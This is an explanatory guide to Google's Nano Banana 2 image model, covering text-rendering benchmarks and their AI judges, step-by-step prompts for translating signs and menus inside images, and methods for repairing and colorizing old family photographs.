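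These results seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's warning that Nano Banana 2 is poor at long paragraphs and full pages. Much of the text may still have been large enough to draw. The benchmark used each model's standard settings, which for Nano Banana 2 probably means a 1K picture with about a million pixels. If text covers half the picture and has 2,387 characters, each character has about 220 pixels, or a space roughly 10 pixels wide and 21 high. Allowing for the gap between lines, lowercase letters would be about 9 pixels high, which is small but readable. On the same assumptions, the letters in the benchmark's longest prompt, which has 5,230 characters, would be about 6 pixels high, like the small print on the festival poster at 1K.

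Another explanation is that the judge is too generous. It gives each picture an overall mark and doesn't count characters, so Nano Banana 2's fidelity mark of 95.90 over the whole test doesn't mean that 95.9% of the characters were right. If it did, a text of 2,387 characters would contain about 98 errors.

Most of the models scored higher for clarity than for fidelity. Nano Banana 2 received 98.68 for clarity, almost 3 points more than for fidelity. Sharp lettering is therefore a poor sign that the words are correct. A faster version of Z-Image, for example, received 74.41 for clarity but 40.75 for fidelity.

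### AI models as judges

An AI judge tends to miss spelling errors because it may read the word it expects. If "restaurant" is misspelled as "restuarant" on a sign, for example, the judge may still read "restaurant". *UltraText Bench* cites earlier research that found this kind of silent correction. Character-recognition software sometimes misreads correct letters, so it tends to report spelling errors that aren't there.

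Q-Judger can score pictures too low or too high. In one example from *UltraText Bench*, it gave a picture of a chat zero for accuracy and completeness, although some of the requested text was visible. In another, it gave top marks to a picture of computer code with damaged small characters. The paper describes an evaluation with ten people but doesn't report how often they agreed with Q-Judger, so it is unclear how common such errors are. Scores that are too high are more worrying for anyone printing small text, because Google expects Nano Banana 2 to fail at small text.

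BizGenEval's judge is Gemini 3 Flash, the model on which Nano Banana 2 is based, so the two may share some errors. If Gemini 3 Flash classifies a malformed letter as correct, Nano Banana 2 may be more likely to draw it, and the judge won't mark it as an error.

Such a bias wouldn't explain why Pro beat Nano Banana 2. Pro is based on a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, so a judge that favored the model most closely related to itself would have favored Nano Banana 2 and understated Pro's lead. The bias would matter more for comparisons with other companies' models, such as on hard text questions, where Nano Banana 2 scored 83.4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 40.4.

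Li, Zeng and colleagues compared the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with people and found that the two gave the same answer in 90.9% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with people less often, in 84.2% of cases. The choice of a Google judge is unlikely to explain the whole 43-point gap, because the gap amounts to at least two extra failures in every ten questions, while Gemini disagreed with people in about one case in ten.

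The check provides less support for the judge's accuracy on small differences. Fifty people answered ten benchmark questions each, or about 500 in total, covering five image models, including Pro but not Nano Banana 2. The judge disagreed with people on about 9% of questions, while the text gap between Pro and Nano Banana 2 is about 1.5%. The judge's errors would mostly cancel out if they affected both models equally, but nobody has checked whether they do. The judge gave GPT-Image-1.5 almost the same scores in three trials, but that doesn't rule out errors it makes every time, such as misreading the same word.

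Li, Hu and colleagues criticize another benchmark for relying on Gemini, arguing that its scores reflect any biases Gemini has. They instead trained Q-Judger on more than 130,000 pictures that 80 art-school graduates had marked. On the Chinese prompts, its ranking of the 18 models had a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match) with the experts' ranking.

That figure is less impressive for the top models. Q-Judger placed GPT Image 1.5 between Nano Banana 2 and Pro, with all three within half a point of each other. The human experts gave GPT Image 1.5 only 7.43 out of 10, more than a point below both Google models. A judge can distinguish strong models from weak ones and still rank the best few unreliably. Nano Banana 2's tiny lead over Pro on this benchmark is therefore not meaningful, although the experts' near-identical ratings are decent evidence that the two are close overall.

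None of these benchmarks reports how many characters a human reader found wrong. A user can get a more useful number for a particular job by generating ten versions of a typical poster or menu, proofreading each one, and counting the versions with no errors.

### Newer models

OpenAI's next model, GPT Image 2, has overtaken Nano Banana 2. In Qwen-Image-Bench, from May 2026, it scored 64.69 overall on the Chinese prompts, almost 5 points more than Nano Banana 2, and text layout was among its strongest aspects. In UltraText Bench, from October, it led by 99.35 to 97.00, even though the researchers ran it at its low quality setting. Its lead was larger for fidelity, at 99.23 to 95.90. The same judge scored both tests, so they aren't fully independent evidence, but Qwen-Image-Bench's expert raters also preferred GPT Image 2, by 9.10 to 8.71.

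*UltraText Bench* appeared in the same month as Nano Banana 2.1 but tested only the older model. It would also be a poor test of Google's claim that 2.1 renders text better, since Nano Banana 2 already scores 97 and the judge misses some small errors. BizGenEval's hard questions leave more room for improvement. Nano Banana 2.1 uses the medium thinking level by default, which might well raise its score on the knowledge prompts even if its lettering is no better, so a fair comparison would set both models to the same thinking level.

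## Translating the text inside an image

To translate the text in an image, a model has to read the original words, translate them, fit the translation into the available space, match the lettering and leave the rest of the image unchanged. *FlowTranslator* (Li, Ye et al., 2026) describes the traditional approach, which uses separate programs to read, translate and draw the text. Nano Banana 2 handles the whole job in one request, which is convenient but makes errors harder to trace, because a wrong word in the finished image could come from reading, translating or fitting the text.

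In the one large published test of its text editing across languages, Nano Banana 2 did almost as well on average in other languages as in English. It did less well at keeping the layout unchanged. Nobody seems to have published separate scores for Arabic, Hebrew or Hindi.

### How each part can fail

The model has to read the text before it can translate it, and missing a single letter can make the translation wrong. If it misses an s in the French "poisson du jour" (fish of the day), the correct translation of what it read is "poison of the day".

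The model also has to work out which words belong together. A menu may split "Fish and chips" over two lines, or have two columns that a careless reader would read straight across. In *VISTA-Bench*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, to transcribe and group the text in pictures, then had people correct the results. Across ten widely used languages, the reviewers changed the wording or grouping in an average of 42.7% of pictures. Many of those changes were probably small, but they were common enough to make it worth checking a transcription before translating it.

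Even if the model reads every word correctly, it can choose the wrong meaning. "Draft" above a bar tap means beer from a barrel, but a German translation might use "Entwurf", which means a draft of a document. Lv and colleagues tested this step on 2,228 pictures in 22 languages. The models returned plain text, and an AI judge checked each translation against a list of points it had to get right. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74 out of 100 overall, with 76 for dining pictures such as menus and 69 for transport pictures such as road signs. Nano Banana 2 is based on the older Gemini 3 Flash, so it may well translate less accurately. Burmese was the hardest source language for all six models compared by language, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 51 on it.

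A correct translation may not fit in the space of the original text. "Speed limit" has 11 characters, while the German "Geschwindigkeitsbegrenzung" has 26. To fit on one line of the same width, the letters have to shrink to about 42% of their original size. Letters 24 pixels high would end up about 10 pixels high, close to the size where blur becomes a problem. The model can also use narrower letters, break the word or enlarge the sign, but each changes the design.

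Matching the original lettering is a separate skill from spelling the words correctly. A bakery's hand-painted sign may come back with perfect German in a clean modern typeface, which matters to the bakery but not to a tourist who only wants to read the sign. The model also redraws the whole picture, so it can make unrequested changes to the background, such as giving a poster in the window behind the sign a different face or a new slogan.

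### Asking for translation or localization

Google's examples mix translation with localization. The prompt that moved Raisinghani's wildlife sign to an Indian setting, with its text in Hindi, began "Take this concept". That wording lets the model redraw everything, including the sign's drawings of local birds and flowers. Birds native to India would improve the localized sign, but any new bird would be an error in a plain translation.

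The Global Ad Localizer, a demonstration app that Fortin and Alessio described, also combines the two jobs. An advertiser might welcome a different street in the background but not a different bottle, so the prompt should list what may change and what must stay.

The two jobs are easy to separate in a prompt. For the wildlife sign, the requests could look like this:

| Aim | Request |
|---|---|
| Translation only | Replace the English words on the sign with the Hindi text below. Keep the drawings, the sign, the plants and the framing exactly the same. |
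| Localization only | Move this sign to a forest in India and replace the drawings with birds and flowers native to that forest. Keep the English words exactly the same. |
| Both | Move this sign to a forest in India, replace the drawings with local birds and flowers, and replace the English words with the Hindi text below. |

Terms such as "localize", "adapt" and "for the Indian market" can lead the model to change the scenery, so they don't belong in a request for translation alone. The user also needs to decide explicitly how to handle prices and units. Changing "2 miles" to "3.2 km" is localization, and changing "$5" to "€5" is an error unless the price is the same in both currencies.

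### A menu from English to German

The safest procedure is to finalize the translated wording before the model generates the image. For example, a British café might want a German version of a photograph of its chalkboard menu for its website.

The owner first lists every piece of text on the board, including prices and small notices, either by typing it out or by asking a chatbot to transcribe it. The owner should then check the list against the photograph. Text that should stay in English, such as the café's name, goes on a separate list.

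Next comes the translation, still as plain text. A German speaker should approve it, because this is the last point at which a correction costs nothing. The approved list might be:

| On the board | German | Characters, without the price |
|---|---|---|
| TODAY | HEUTE | 5 → 5 |
| Soup of the day £4.50 | Tagessuppe £4.50 | 15 → 10 |
| Chips £3.50 | Pommes frites £3.50 | 5 → 13 |
| Jacket potato £6.00 | Ofenkartoffel £6.00 | 13 → 13 |
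| Please order at the counter | Bitte an der Theke bestellen | 27 → 28 |

A model might leave "Chips" unchanged because Germans also use the word, but in German it usually means potato crisps, so the menu would list the wrong dish. The correct translation, "Pommes frites", is more than twice as long, so the owner should check that it fits in the space before the price. If it doesn't, "Pommes" is a common short form.

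The prompt then asks only for a replacement:

> Edit this photo by replacing the English words on the chalkboard with German. Change "TODAY" to "HEUTE", "Soup of the day" to "Tagessuppe", "Chips" to "Pommes frites", "Jacket potato" to "Ofenkartoffel" and "Please order at the counter" to "Bitte an der Theke bestellen". Match the chalk handwriting and keep each line in its place. Keep the prices, the board, the wall, the people and the framing exactly the same.

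This means the model doesn't have to read or translate the text, but it can still draw the words badly. When Li, Ye and colleagues gave their own system the correct Chinese text to put into photographs of English signs, it reached only 40.1% exact-match accuracy. The six other editing systems in the comparison scored lower, and none of them was a Nano Banana model.

To check the words, someone transcribes the text in the finished picture and compares it with the approved list, including the prices. If the user can't read the language, character-recognition software can transcribe it, or a chatbot can, preferably in a new conversation that doesn't contain the right answer. A chatbot may overlook a misspelling, as AI judges do, and Li, Ye and colleagues warn that recognition software makes drawn text look worse than it is. A mismatch therefore shows where to look more closely, but a German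 speaker is still needed even when the text matches.

To check the pictures, the owner can put the original and the translation in two layers of an image editor and switch between them, which makes anything that moved or changed shape easy to see. *Vectra* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful checklist for product pictures, with eight kinds of visual defect that affect the text and six that affect the rest of the scene. It also multiplies the score for accuracy, which covers invented and missing content, by the score for style. This makes sense for a menu, because attractive chalk lettering doesn't make up for a missing dish. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a picture with perfect style and an accuracy of 0.2 gets 20 out of 100, while a simple average would give it 60.

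If the only mistake is a misspelled word, a small follow-up edit may fix it. If the wall or the people have changed, it is better to start again from the original photograph, because the altered picture has lost details. In many photographs, the user can avoid this problem by cutting the translated board out of the new picture and pasting it over the old board in the original. Everything outside the board then keeps its original pixels, as long as the model hasn't shifted the framing.

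### The GDELT Project's infographics

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, has tried to translate crowded illustrated posters with Nano Banana Pro rather than Nano Banana 2.

In GDELT Project's *Legislative Experiments With Gemini*, the team made an English poster about a California bill and asked Pro for the same image with all the text in Spanish. Every attempt produced Spanish text but an entirely different poster. Pro did better with a poster about an Estonian waste law, keeping the layout when it translated the text into English but leaving a few words in Estonian. When the team later asked for an Estonian version of an English poster, the image changed again.

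The team concluded that it may be better to have the model design a new poster for each language. This is reasonable when the pictures are only decoration, and the model can then choose imagery that suits each audience. With public information, though, each new poster may select or summarize the facts differently, so someone has to check every version against the law as well as the English poster. The advice also doesn't help with a photograph of a real sign.

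In GDELT Project's *Addressing The Text Rendering & Translation Issues Of Our Nano Banana Pro Experiments*, the team changed both the prompt and the resolution. The new prompt asked for Spanish text in place and added "Don't change any of the layout or image". The team generated a poster at 1K, 2K and 4K, and then requested a translation in each session:

| Resolution | Text in the English poster | Spanish version |
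|---|---|---|
| 1K | Partly illegible | A very different poster |
| 2K | Legible | Same layout, translated in place |
| 4K | Legible | A completely different layout |

Higher resolution fixed the blurred text, as expected from the number of pixels available for small print. Its effect on translation is much less clear, because the 2K translation succeeded and the 4K one failed. The team reported one translation at each resolution, each from a different poster, so the success at 2K may have been luck.

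Results from a set of embassy posters make luck seem a more likely explanation. GDELT Project's *How Embassies Can Use Google's New Nano Banana Pro* used the same wording for translations into languages including Estonian, Spanish, Ukrainian and Indonesian. It reported no layout change in a 4K poster or a 1K poster, although both resolutions had failed before. It also reported that the pictures changed in two of the seven translations.

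The team retried both failures with a more forceful prompt, telling the model in capitals to change only the text. The first poster now had the right layout. The second, which the team also regenerated at 4K, became legible but still didn't match the original. The capitals may have helped with the first poster, or a second attempt with the old prompt might have worked too. Repeating the request from the original image takes little effort and is worth trying before giving up.

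These reports cover layout and legibility. The team didn't say whether speakers of the languages checked the translations, so a poster that kept its layout may still contain translation errors.

### Movie titles in *LoGAN*

Movie titles are a harder test of lettering. *LoGAN* (Yuan, Cheng and Klein, 2026) describes a Netflix system that redraws a title in another language while keeping its font, spacing and texture. The paper compares the system with the first Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro, but not with Nano Banana 2. The prompt supplied the translated title, so the comparison tests drawing rather than translation.

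The researchers took fonts that contain the letters of both languages and used them to make the correct answer for each title. They then measured how close each model's version came to it, using five measures:

- PSNR compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. The formula is 10 × log10(MAX² / MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference. Higher is better.
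- SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Identical pictures score 1.
- LPIPS measures the distance between features that a neural network finds in the pictures. Lower is better.
- DreamSim is a similar distance, from a network trained to match people's judgments of likeness. Lower is better.
- CLIP similarity compares the numerical summaries that CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, makes of the two pictures. Higher is better.

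The results below separate Chinese, Japanese and Korean (42 titles) from the other languages (254 titles), which use the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets:

| Languages | Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | DreamSim | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | Nano Banana | 7.66 | 0.622 | 0.588 | 0.101 | 0.920 |
| | Nano Banana Pro | 9.06 | 0.635 | 0.429 | 0.082 | 0.949 |
| | LoGAN | 9.49 | 0.692 | 0.446 | 0.076 | 0.948 |
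| Other languages | Nano Banana | 8.99 | 0.638 | 0.481 | 0.084 | 0.922 |
| | Nano Banana Pro | 9.34 | 0.611 | 0.392 | 0.084 | 0.944 |
| | LoGAN | 10.08 | 0.684 | 0.373 | 0.072 | 0.944 |

The PSNR scores are very low. A score of 9.06 means a pixel is typically off by about 35% of the range from black to white. Much of this error comes from position, because a black letter that is a few pixels too far left counts as an error both where it is and where it should be. When the researchers cropped the titles into single letters, the first Nano Banana's PSNR rose to 15.75 and LoGAN's to 18.67.

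Pro improved on the first Nano Banana on all five measures in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In the other languages it improved on three, tied on DreamSim and was worse on SSIM. Yuan and colleagues write that LoGAN still outperforms Pro in both groups, but the table shows Pro slightly ahead on LPIPS and CLIP in the first group and level on CLIP in the second.

None of the five measures tests whether the text is correct, so a wrong Chinese character can score well if it has the right brushstrokes, and the right character scores badly if it is in the wrong place. The most useful result for translation is therefore a font designer's review of 80 titles. The designer found that the first Nano Banana had drawn the requested text correctly in only 19. In the Norwegian title "I bølger og krig", for example, it got the ø wrong. The designer also judged 52.9% of LoGAN's logos ready for production,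 but none of Nano Banana's.

Nobody repeated the designer's check with Pro, so we don't know how many of its titles were correct, despite its better scores. Decorative movie lettering is much harder to copy than a printed menu, and the 80 titles came from only five movies. The results are a good reason not to use Google's older model for logos, but they are weak evidence of how Nano Banana 2 would handle an ordinary sign. The comparison also leaves out Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi.

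### Tests of Nano Banana 2 by language

*MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) tested Nano Banana 2 and 11 other models in 12 languages, including some with right-to-left or Indic scripts, such as Arabic, Hebrew and Bengali. Researchers made 300 posters in each language and asked the models for the same edits in every language. An AI judge scored the results from 0 to 5. Nano Banana 2 came first overall, averaging 4.10 in English and 4.00 in the other languages. The runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5, averaged 4.05 in English and 3.53 in the others.

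Across all 12 models, the drop from English was largest for Hebrew (0.86), Arabic (0.78) and Bengali (0.70), and smallest for Spanish and Dutch (0.18 each). These averages include some very weak models, so they don't show how Nano Banana 2 did in each language. Its own average drop was 0.1, but it could still have a serious problem in one language. For example, it could have matched its English score in ten of the other languages and scored 1.1 points lower in the eleventh.

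Typical errors differ by script. In Arabic and Hebrew, models can put the letters in the wrong order while the poster still looks fine. In Vietnamese, one missing dot turns "mẹ" (mother) into "me" (tamarind). Nano Banana 2 scored 4.79 out of 5 for this kind of accuracy across all the languages. Native speakers also scored a sample of pictures from all the models, and they agreed fairly strongly with the judge (a weighted kappa of 0.76).

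Its weakest score, 3.15, was for leaving the rest of the poster unchanged, yet it came first in a pixel comparison of the background. The results may differ because the researchers aligned each picture with the original before comparing pixels, which hides a shift in framing. Someone who needs a translated label to line up with an existing package would notice the shift.

*MULTITEXTEDIT* only partly tests translation, because the prompts supplied the new text and only 45 of the 300 posters involved replacing words. The rest involved edits such as deleting text or changing its color.

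*TransAnyText* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation of text in pictures from online shops. The test covered ten languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian, but none written from right to left or in an Indic script. The researchers found that Nano Banana 2 and two other commercial models, as a group, translated well and made realistic pictures, but were inconsistent at preserving fonts and other parts of a brand's look. The researchers were presenting a rival system, which they say translated better in most language directions, but their criticism of the fonts is still believable because it matches what the font designer saw in the first Nano Banana.

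Professional translators don't seem to have published any assessment of Nano Banana 2. The most detailed report from a user is *Can AI Ads Cause an International Incident?*, by a software engineer in Vietnam who had the model make souvenir pamphlets in seven languages in March 2026, with one attempt per language. The model wrote the text itself, so this didn't test translation either. The engineer checked each Vietnamese accent and found them all correct, but the small Thai print was hard to read because its vowel and tone marks blurred together. The Arabic ran from right to left and its letters seemed to join properly, though the engineer can't read Arabic and recommended having a native speaker check it.

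The Hindi pamphlet, for spiced tea, received one of the highest scores, partly for its list of ingredients, which the engineer praised as accurate. The engineer didn't notice that the pamphlet advertises six natural spices but names only five: cardamom, ginger, cinnamon, clove and black pepper.

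## Repairing and colorizing an old photo

After translating a menu, the café owner can check the result against an approved list of words. An old photograph offers nothing so definite. If a crease runs through someone's mouth, the scan doesn't show what the mouth looked like, and the model fills the gap with something plausible. A good procedure keeps such guesses to a minimum and makes them easy to find afterwards. The order of work is:

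1. Scan the print and keep the scan unchanged.
2. Decide whether to repair the photo only or also add color.
3. Write a prompt that lists the damage and everything that must stay the same.
4. Generate several versions.
5. Compare the faces, hands, clothing and lettering with the scan.
6. Save the result as a separate, labeled file.

### Scanning the print

Sameh Al Tawil's restoration guide *Tutorial* (2026), on the website دليل الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI Guide), recommends a scanning resolution of at least 600 dots per inch for 10-by-15-centimeter prints, 1,200 for wallet-sized prints and 2,400 or more for negatives and slides. Allen's *Restore your family photos in 60 seconds* also gives 600 as the minimum.

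A 10-by-15-centimeter print scanned at 600 dots per inch becomes an image of about 2,360 by 3,540 pixels, or 8.4 million in all. The free Gemini app returns only about a million pixels, so a face one centimeter wide on the print shrinks from about 236 pixels across to about 85. Even a flawless repair from the free app therefore can't hold as much detail as the scan, which is a good reason to keep the scan. Developers can avoid this loss of resolution by requesting 4K.

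Both guides prefer TIFF or PNG to JPEG, which discards some detail and leaves small blocky marks that an image model may treat as texture. Al Tawil advises switching off the scanner's dust removal, sharpening and color correction, because they alter the picture before anyone has an unaltered scan of it.

Komando (2026), in *The free AI that brings your old family photos back to life*, suggests scanning in color even when the print is black and white. A yellow stain or a blue pen mark stands out from the grays in a color scan but looks like any other dark patch in a gray one. People without a scanner can use Google's free PhotoScan app, which Komando recommends for avoiding glare. The back of the print is worth scanning too, since a date or a studio stamp can help settle questions about color later.

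### Repair only, or color as well

Adding color changes a photo much more than repairing damage does. Anthony Morganti, who makes videos about photo editing, tried both with Nano Banana Pro inside Photoshop, according to Fstoppers' *How To Easily Restore Damaged Family Photos With Photoshop’s New AI*. With the prompt "repair, restore, and remove yellow color cast", the faces stayed recognizable. When he asked the model to "repair, restore, and colorize", hats and costume details changed, and a dog began to look different.

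A few pictures aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but the difference is unsurprising because colorizing changes the whole image while repair only needs to change the damaged areas. It is therefore best to make a repaired black-and-white version first and treat the color version as optional.

Some prints have yellowed with age, but many old prints were brown when new. Morganti also ran a shorter prompt that left the sepia tone in place, and the mood of the picture was noticeably different. If nobody knows whether the tone is original, keeping it is the more cautious choice.

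### Why gray doesn't reveal the original color

A black-and-white photograph records how bright each point was and discards its color. A common formula for converting a digital color picture to gray is

gray = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Take a raspberry red with the values (220, 70, 115) and a sea green with the values (60, 150, 122):

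- Red: 0.299 × 220 + 0.587 × 70 + 0.114 × 115 = 120.0
- Green: 0.299 × 60 + 0.587 × 150 + 0.114 × 122 = 119.9

A red dress and a green dress can become the same gray in a black-and-white photo. If that gray has a value of about 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 112,000 different colors could have produced it, so no model can determine the original color from the gray alone.

Old film makes the problem worse because it didn't follow this formula. Early plates responded mainly to blue light, and later film also responded to green but still recorded red as dark. Film that responded to all colors became common only between the world wars, and many amateurs kept using the older kind for years. As a rough illustration, if a film ignored red light completely, the first term of the formula would disappear, and the red dress would have a brightness of 54 and the green one 102. The red dress would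 look almost black in the print, and a model trained mostly on modern photographs may well color it black or navy.

A model can recognize objects and give them their usual colors. This works well for grass and fairly well for skin, but a dress, a tie or a car could have been almost any color. In *AI Colorization Rabbit Hole*, Toback (2026) gave many AI tools the same 1950s sepia portrait with the prompt "Colorize this photo." Gemini made the tie a bright, almost electric blue, and MyHeritage's tool made the coat pink. Toback ranked Gemini's result as the most obviously artificial and preferred those from Krea Edit and Seedream 4.5.

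Toback ran the test just before Google released Nano Banana 2 and didn't state which Nano Banana model Gemini used. The ranking is based on how natural the colors looked. A muted gray tie might look more convincing than an electric blue one and still be the wrong color.

### Writing the repair prompt

A vague prompt leaves the model to decide what counts as damage. Riverbend Journal's *Pushing the Limits* (2025) describes giving Nano Banana Pro a picture from a printed family history book with only the prompt "restore and increase resolution". The result left the writer "gobsmacked", but something that looked like tape remained across the top. The prompt hadn't mentioned this pale strip, which could have been part of the scene.

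In *What is ‘Nano Banana’?*, Robart describes a more thorough approach. While preparing a book about family history, Robart asked the chatbot to write a "Master Prompt" for a torn portrait of a boy. The prompt contained a description of the tear, a list of the clothes and the painted backdrop it crossed, and instructions to keep the sepia tone and the grain. It also included the photographer's name from the cardboard mount, so the model had the right letters to draw. Robart was mostly pleased with the result, but the boy's eyes had lost some brightness, and an attempt to correct them made them look "a bit googly".

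Robart doesn't state the exact version, but the article mentions only the first Nano Banana and Pro, so it was probably one of those.

Some of the prompts a chatbot suggests can lead the image model to invent details. For blurry photos, Robart's list included "refine iris and hair texture". If the scan doesn't show the iris, the model can only make one up. For wedding photos, eWeek's *6 AI Photo Restoration Trends* (2026) gives a prompt with a similar problem, an instruction to recover fine details in faces. Al Tawil instead recommends telling the model to leave unreadable areas soft. This is better for a family photo, because an invented eye looks real and hides the fact that the detail is missing.

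The other essential part is the fidelity instruction, the words that tell the model what to leave unchanged. A list is more useful than a general request to "stay faithful", partly because the user can go through the same list when checking the result. For an invented photograph of a soldier and his sister from 1944, the repair prompt might be:

> Repair this scanned black-and-white photo. Remove the crease across the soldier's sleeve, the white scratches on the brick wall and the brown stain above the woman's head. Keep both faces, their expressions, hair, hands and clothing, the badges, the wall and the framing exactly the same. Keep the film grain and leave blurred areas blurred. Do not add color.

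The prompt locates each piece of damage by a nearby object, because Nano Banana 2 sometimes confuses left and right. It also leaves out words such as "enhance" and "stunning", which could lead the model to smooth skin or whiten teeth.

### Adding colors that are known

The family may know some of the colors even though the photograph doesn't show them. Uniform colors are the easiest to find, because museums and collectors have documented them for most armies. A surviving garment is better still, and the user can photograph it in daylight and upload that picture with the old one. Cloth fades, so the inside of a hem or seam is usually closer to the original color than the outside.

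For the soldier and his sister, the second prompt could be:

> Colorize the first photo. The soldier's US Army uniform is olive drab. The woman's dress is the same dark green as the cloth in the second photo. The bricks are dull red. Use muted colors for everything else. Keep the faces, clothing, badges, wall, framing, and all light and dark areas exactly the same.

The color of the dress is now based on evidence, though the model may still apply it imperfectly. The color of the soldier's eyes is still a guess unless a relative remembers it.

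Al Tawil suggests having the model use documented colors for uniforms, flags and vehicles, and cite the reference it used. This can save time, but the user should look up the reference, because a language model can cite a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For everything else, Al Tawil asks for the most likely muted color, which is less jarring than a bright one but is no more certain to be correct.

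Facts in a prompt can also end up in the wrong place. Lon.TV's *Using Gemini AI’s “Nano Banana Pro” To Enhance Old Digital Photos* (2025) describes how technology reviewer Lon Seidman gave Nano Banana Pro a scanned Polaroid, from about 1994, of an Apple PowerBook 180c and an Apple Newton. The model needed hints about what the picture contained. It then drew both devices convincingly but replaced "Macintosh" on the computer with "Powerbook". The hints may have caused the error by supplying the wrong word. A prompt that names an object should therefore also quote any lettering the user can read on it.

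### One request or several steps

Many people repair and colorize a photo in one request. With Komando's prompt, for example, the user asks Gemini to restore and colorize the photo, repair scratches and fading, and sharpen the faces, while keeping everyone the same and adding nothing.

Google does the same in a lesson for programmers, *Build a photo restoration app using Genkit Go and Nano Banana Pro*. The lesson's sample app, GlowUp, sends an old photo to Nano Banana Pro with a single prompt and gets back a repaired color picture, at up to 4K. Google tried it on a public domain photograph from the Library of Congress and declared "Success!" The lesson is a fair introduction to the programming but a poor model for looking after family photos. It includes no step for comparing the output with the original, and the app saves every result under the name "restored", so a second result of the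 same file type in the same folder overwrites the first.

Allen, writing about Nano Banana Pro two days after its release, offers separate prompts for general damage, for deep tears and missing patches, for color, and for blurry faces. Al Tawil recommends five edits in a row: repairing physical damage, correcting fading, restoring faces, optionally adding color, and enlarging the image.

Working in steps makes errors easier to trace, as it does when correcting text. But each step redraws the image, so small changes can build up. Al Tawil acknowledges this and advises against stacking more than about three edits, yet the recommended sequence has four edits, or five with colorization.

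None of these guides compares the two methods on the same photographs. For most family photos, a sensible compromise is to make all the repairs in one request and add color in a second. If the repaired version has a mistake, correcting the prompt and starting again from the scan limits the picture to two edits.

People who know how to use an image editor can avoid most of the unwanted changes by pasting only the repaired areas over the scan. This keeps the original faces, unless the damage crosses them. To add color, they can place the colorized picture in a layer above the scan and set that layer's blend mode to "Color", which takes the color from the top layer and the brightness from the one below. Both methods require the edited picture to have the same framing as the scan.

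### Generating versions and comparing them

Differences between versions made from the same prompt show where the model is guessing. If a man's mouth is closed in one version and shows teeth in another, the scan probably lacks the detail to determine which is right. Al Tawil suggests running the photo through two different models for the same reason. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence that a detail is right, because they may all contain the same wrong guess. The number of versions per request depends on the software. Morganti got one at a time from Nano Banana Pro in Photoshop.

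To compare the scan with the new version, the user can switch between them at full size, as with the translated menu. Al Tawil recommends checking eyes, teeth, ears, hands, jewelry and buttons first, then counting the people and their fingers and reading every letter. A relative who knew the people in the picture can often spot a wrong face that a stranger would accept.

These checks are necessary even when the request seems harmless. On 3 September 2025, the genealogist Mark Thompson gave the first Nano Banana a close-up of Margaret Thompson from about 1885. He asked it only to convert the photo to black and white, improve the contrast and remove spots. Myers shows the result beside the original in *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records*. The model changed the mouth and nose, distorted an ear, altered the neckline and removed a brooch. The brooch matters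 to a family historian because it might survive in someone's jewelry box or appear in another portrait, where it could help identify the wearer.

Very small pictures are riskier still. Seidman also gave Nano Banana Pro digital photos from the late 1990s, many of them only 320 by 240 pixels. A 1K version has about 14 times as many pixels as the 76,800 in such a file, so the model has to generate most of the fine detail. Lon.TV describes the results as mixed but often striking. Added textures and facial details made some pictures look modern, but in a picture of Seidman running with a dog, the face was clearly someone else's.

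For group photos, Al Tawil tells the model to leave any face less than about 40 pixels wide soft. In a picture 320 pixels wide, that means any face that fills less than an eighth of the width. The limit is a rule of thumb with no published test behind it, but it would have applied to many of the faces in files as small as Seidman's.

The user should also check the picture at the size people will see it. In *The Power of Restoring Old Family Photos*, Gemello used another company's tool, Topaz, to open a grandmother's eyes in a picture from the 1990s. The result looked acceptable on a phone and a laptop. On a large printed calendar page, however, the face was the wrong shape, and the grandmother, aged 104, didn't recognize herself. Other relatives, looking from a distance, recognized her easily.

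If a comparison reveals a serious error, starting a new conversation is often better than asking for another correction. Robart once got a picture that looked nothing like the original, tried again in the same chat and failed, then deleted the chat and started over.

### Results with the first Nano Banana and Nano Banana 2

Google's models have been praised as careful restorers since the first Nano Banana. BGR's *Someone Used Google's Nano Banana AI To Colorize Old Photos* covers a series of famous photographs that Rodrigo Bressane repaired and colorized in August 2025, including *Migrant Mother* and a wartime portrait of Winston Churchill. Bressane used the model through an app called Freepik and chose from four versions. The prompt was "Restore and colorize the picture without altering, removing, or adding any detail or element."

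According to BGR, all the pictures kept their original details except the one of US marines raising a flag on Iwo Jima, in which the model altered the flag. Bressane also found the flag too perfect and the colors too strong. The prompt had already forbidden such alterations, yet BGR proposed changing it to prevent them. BGR also admired how realistically the new flag waved, but that is irrelevant in a historical photograph.

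This is the source of the claim that the model "kept the original details", but it is weak evidence about Nano Banana 2, which Google released six months later. The claim rests on one writer's impression of a small set of pictures. The photographs are also so well known that the model may have seen them and colorized copies of them in training, an advantage it would not have with a family snapshot.

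Tom's Guide's *How to colorize black and white photos with Google Gemini* describes a weaker first result from the same model. The writer, David Crookes, uploaded a sepia photograph from the Library of Congress and typed "colorize this photo". The model removed much of the sepia but added hardly any color. Two more prompts for more color brought the picture closer to what Crookes wanted. He then asked for a blue top on the woman, a modern home in the background and sportswear for everyone, and the model made each change.

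Crookes was exploring what the model could do, so the changes weren't failures, but they show how easily a series of requests can go from restoring a photo to inventing details. The model made the top blue because Crookes asked for blue, and a later viewer couldn't tell that the color wasn't based on evidence.

Few accounts of restoring photographs with Nano Banana 2 give a date. The best candidate is a June 2026 Komando article about repairing a picture of an uncle in the free Gemini app. It doesn't name the model, but Nano Banana 2 had been the app's default since February. Komando claims that Gemini keeps faces looking like the real person and that ChatGPT is more likely to change them, but the article shows only one family photo and no systematic comparison. Its prompt also includes instructions to sharpen the faces and keep them exactly the same, which is hard to do with a blurry scan.

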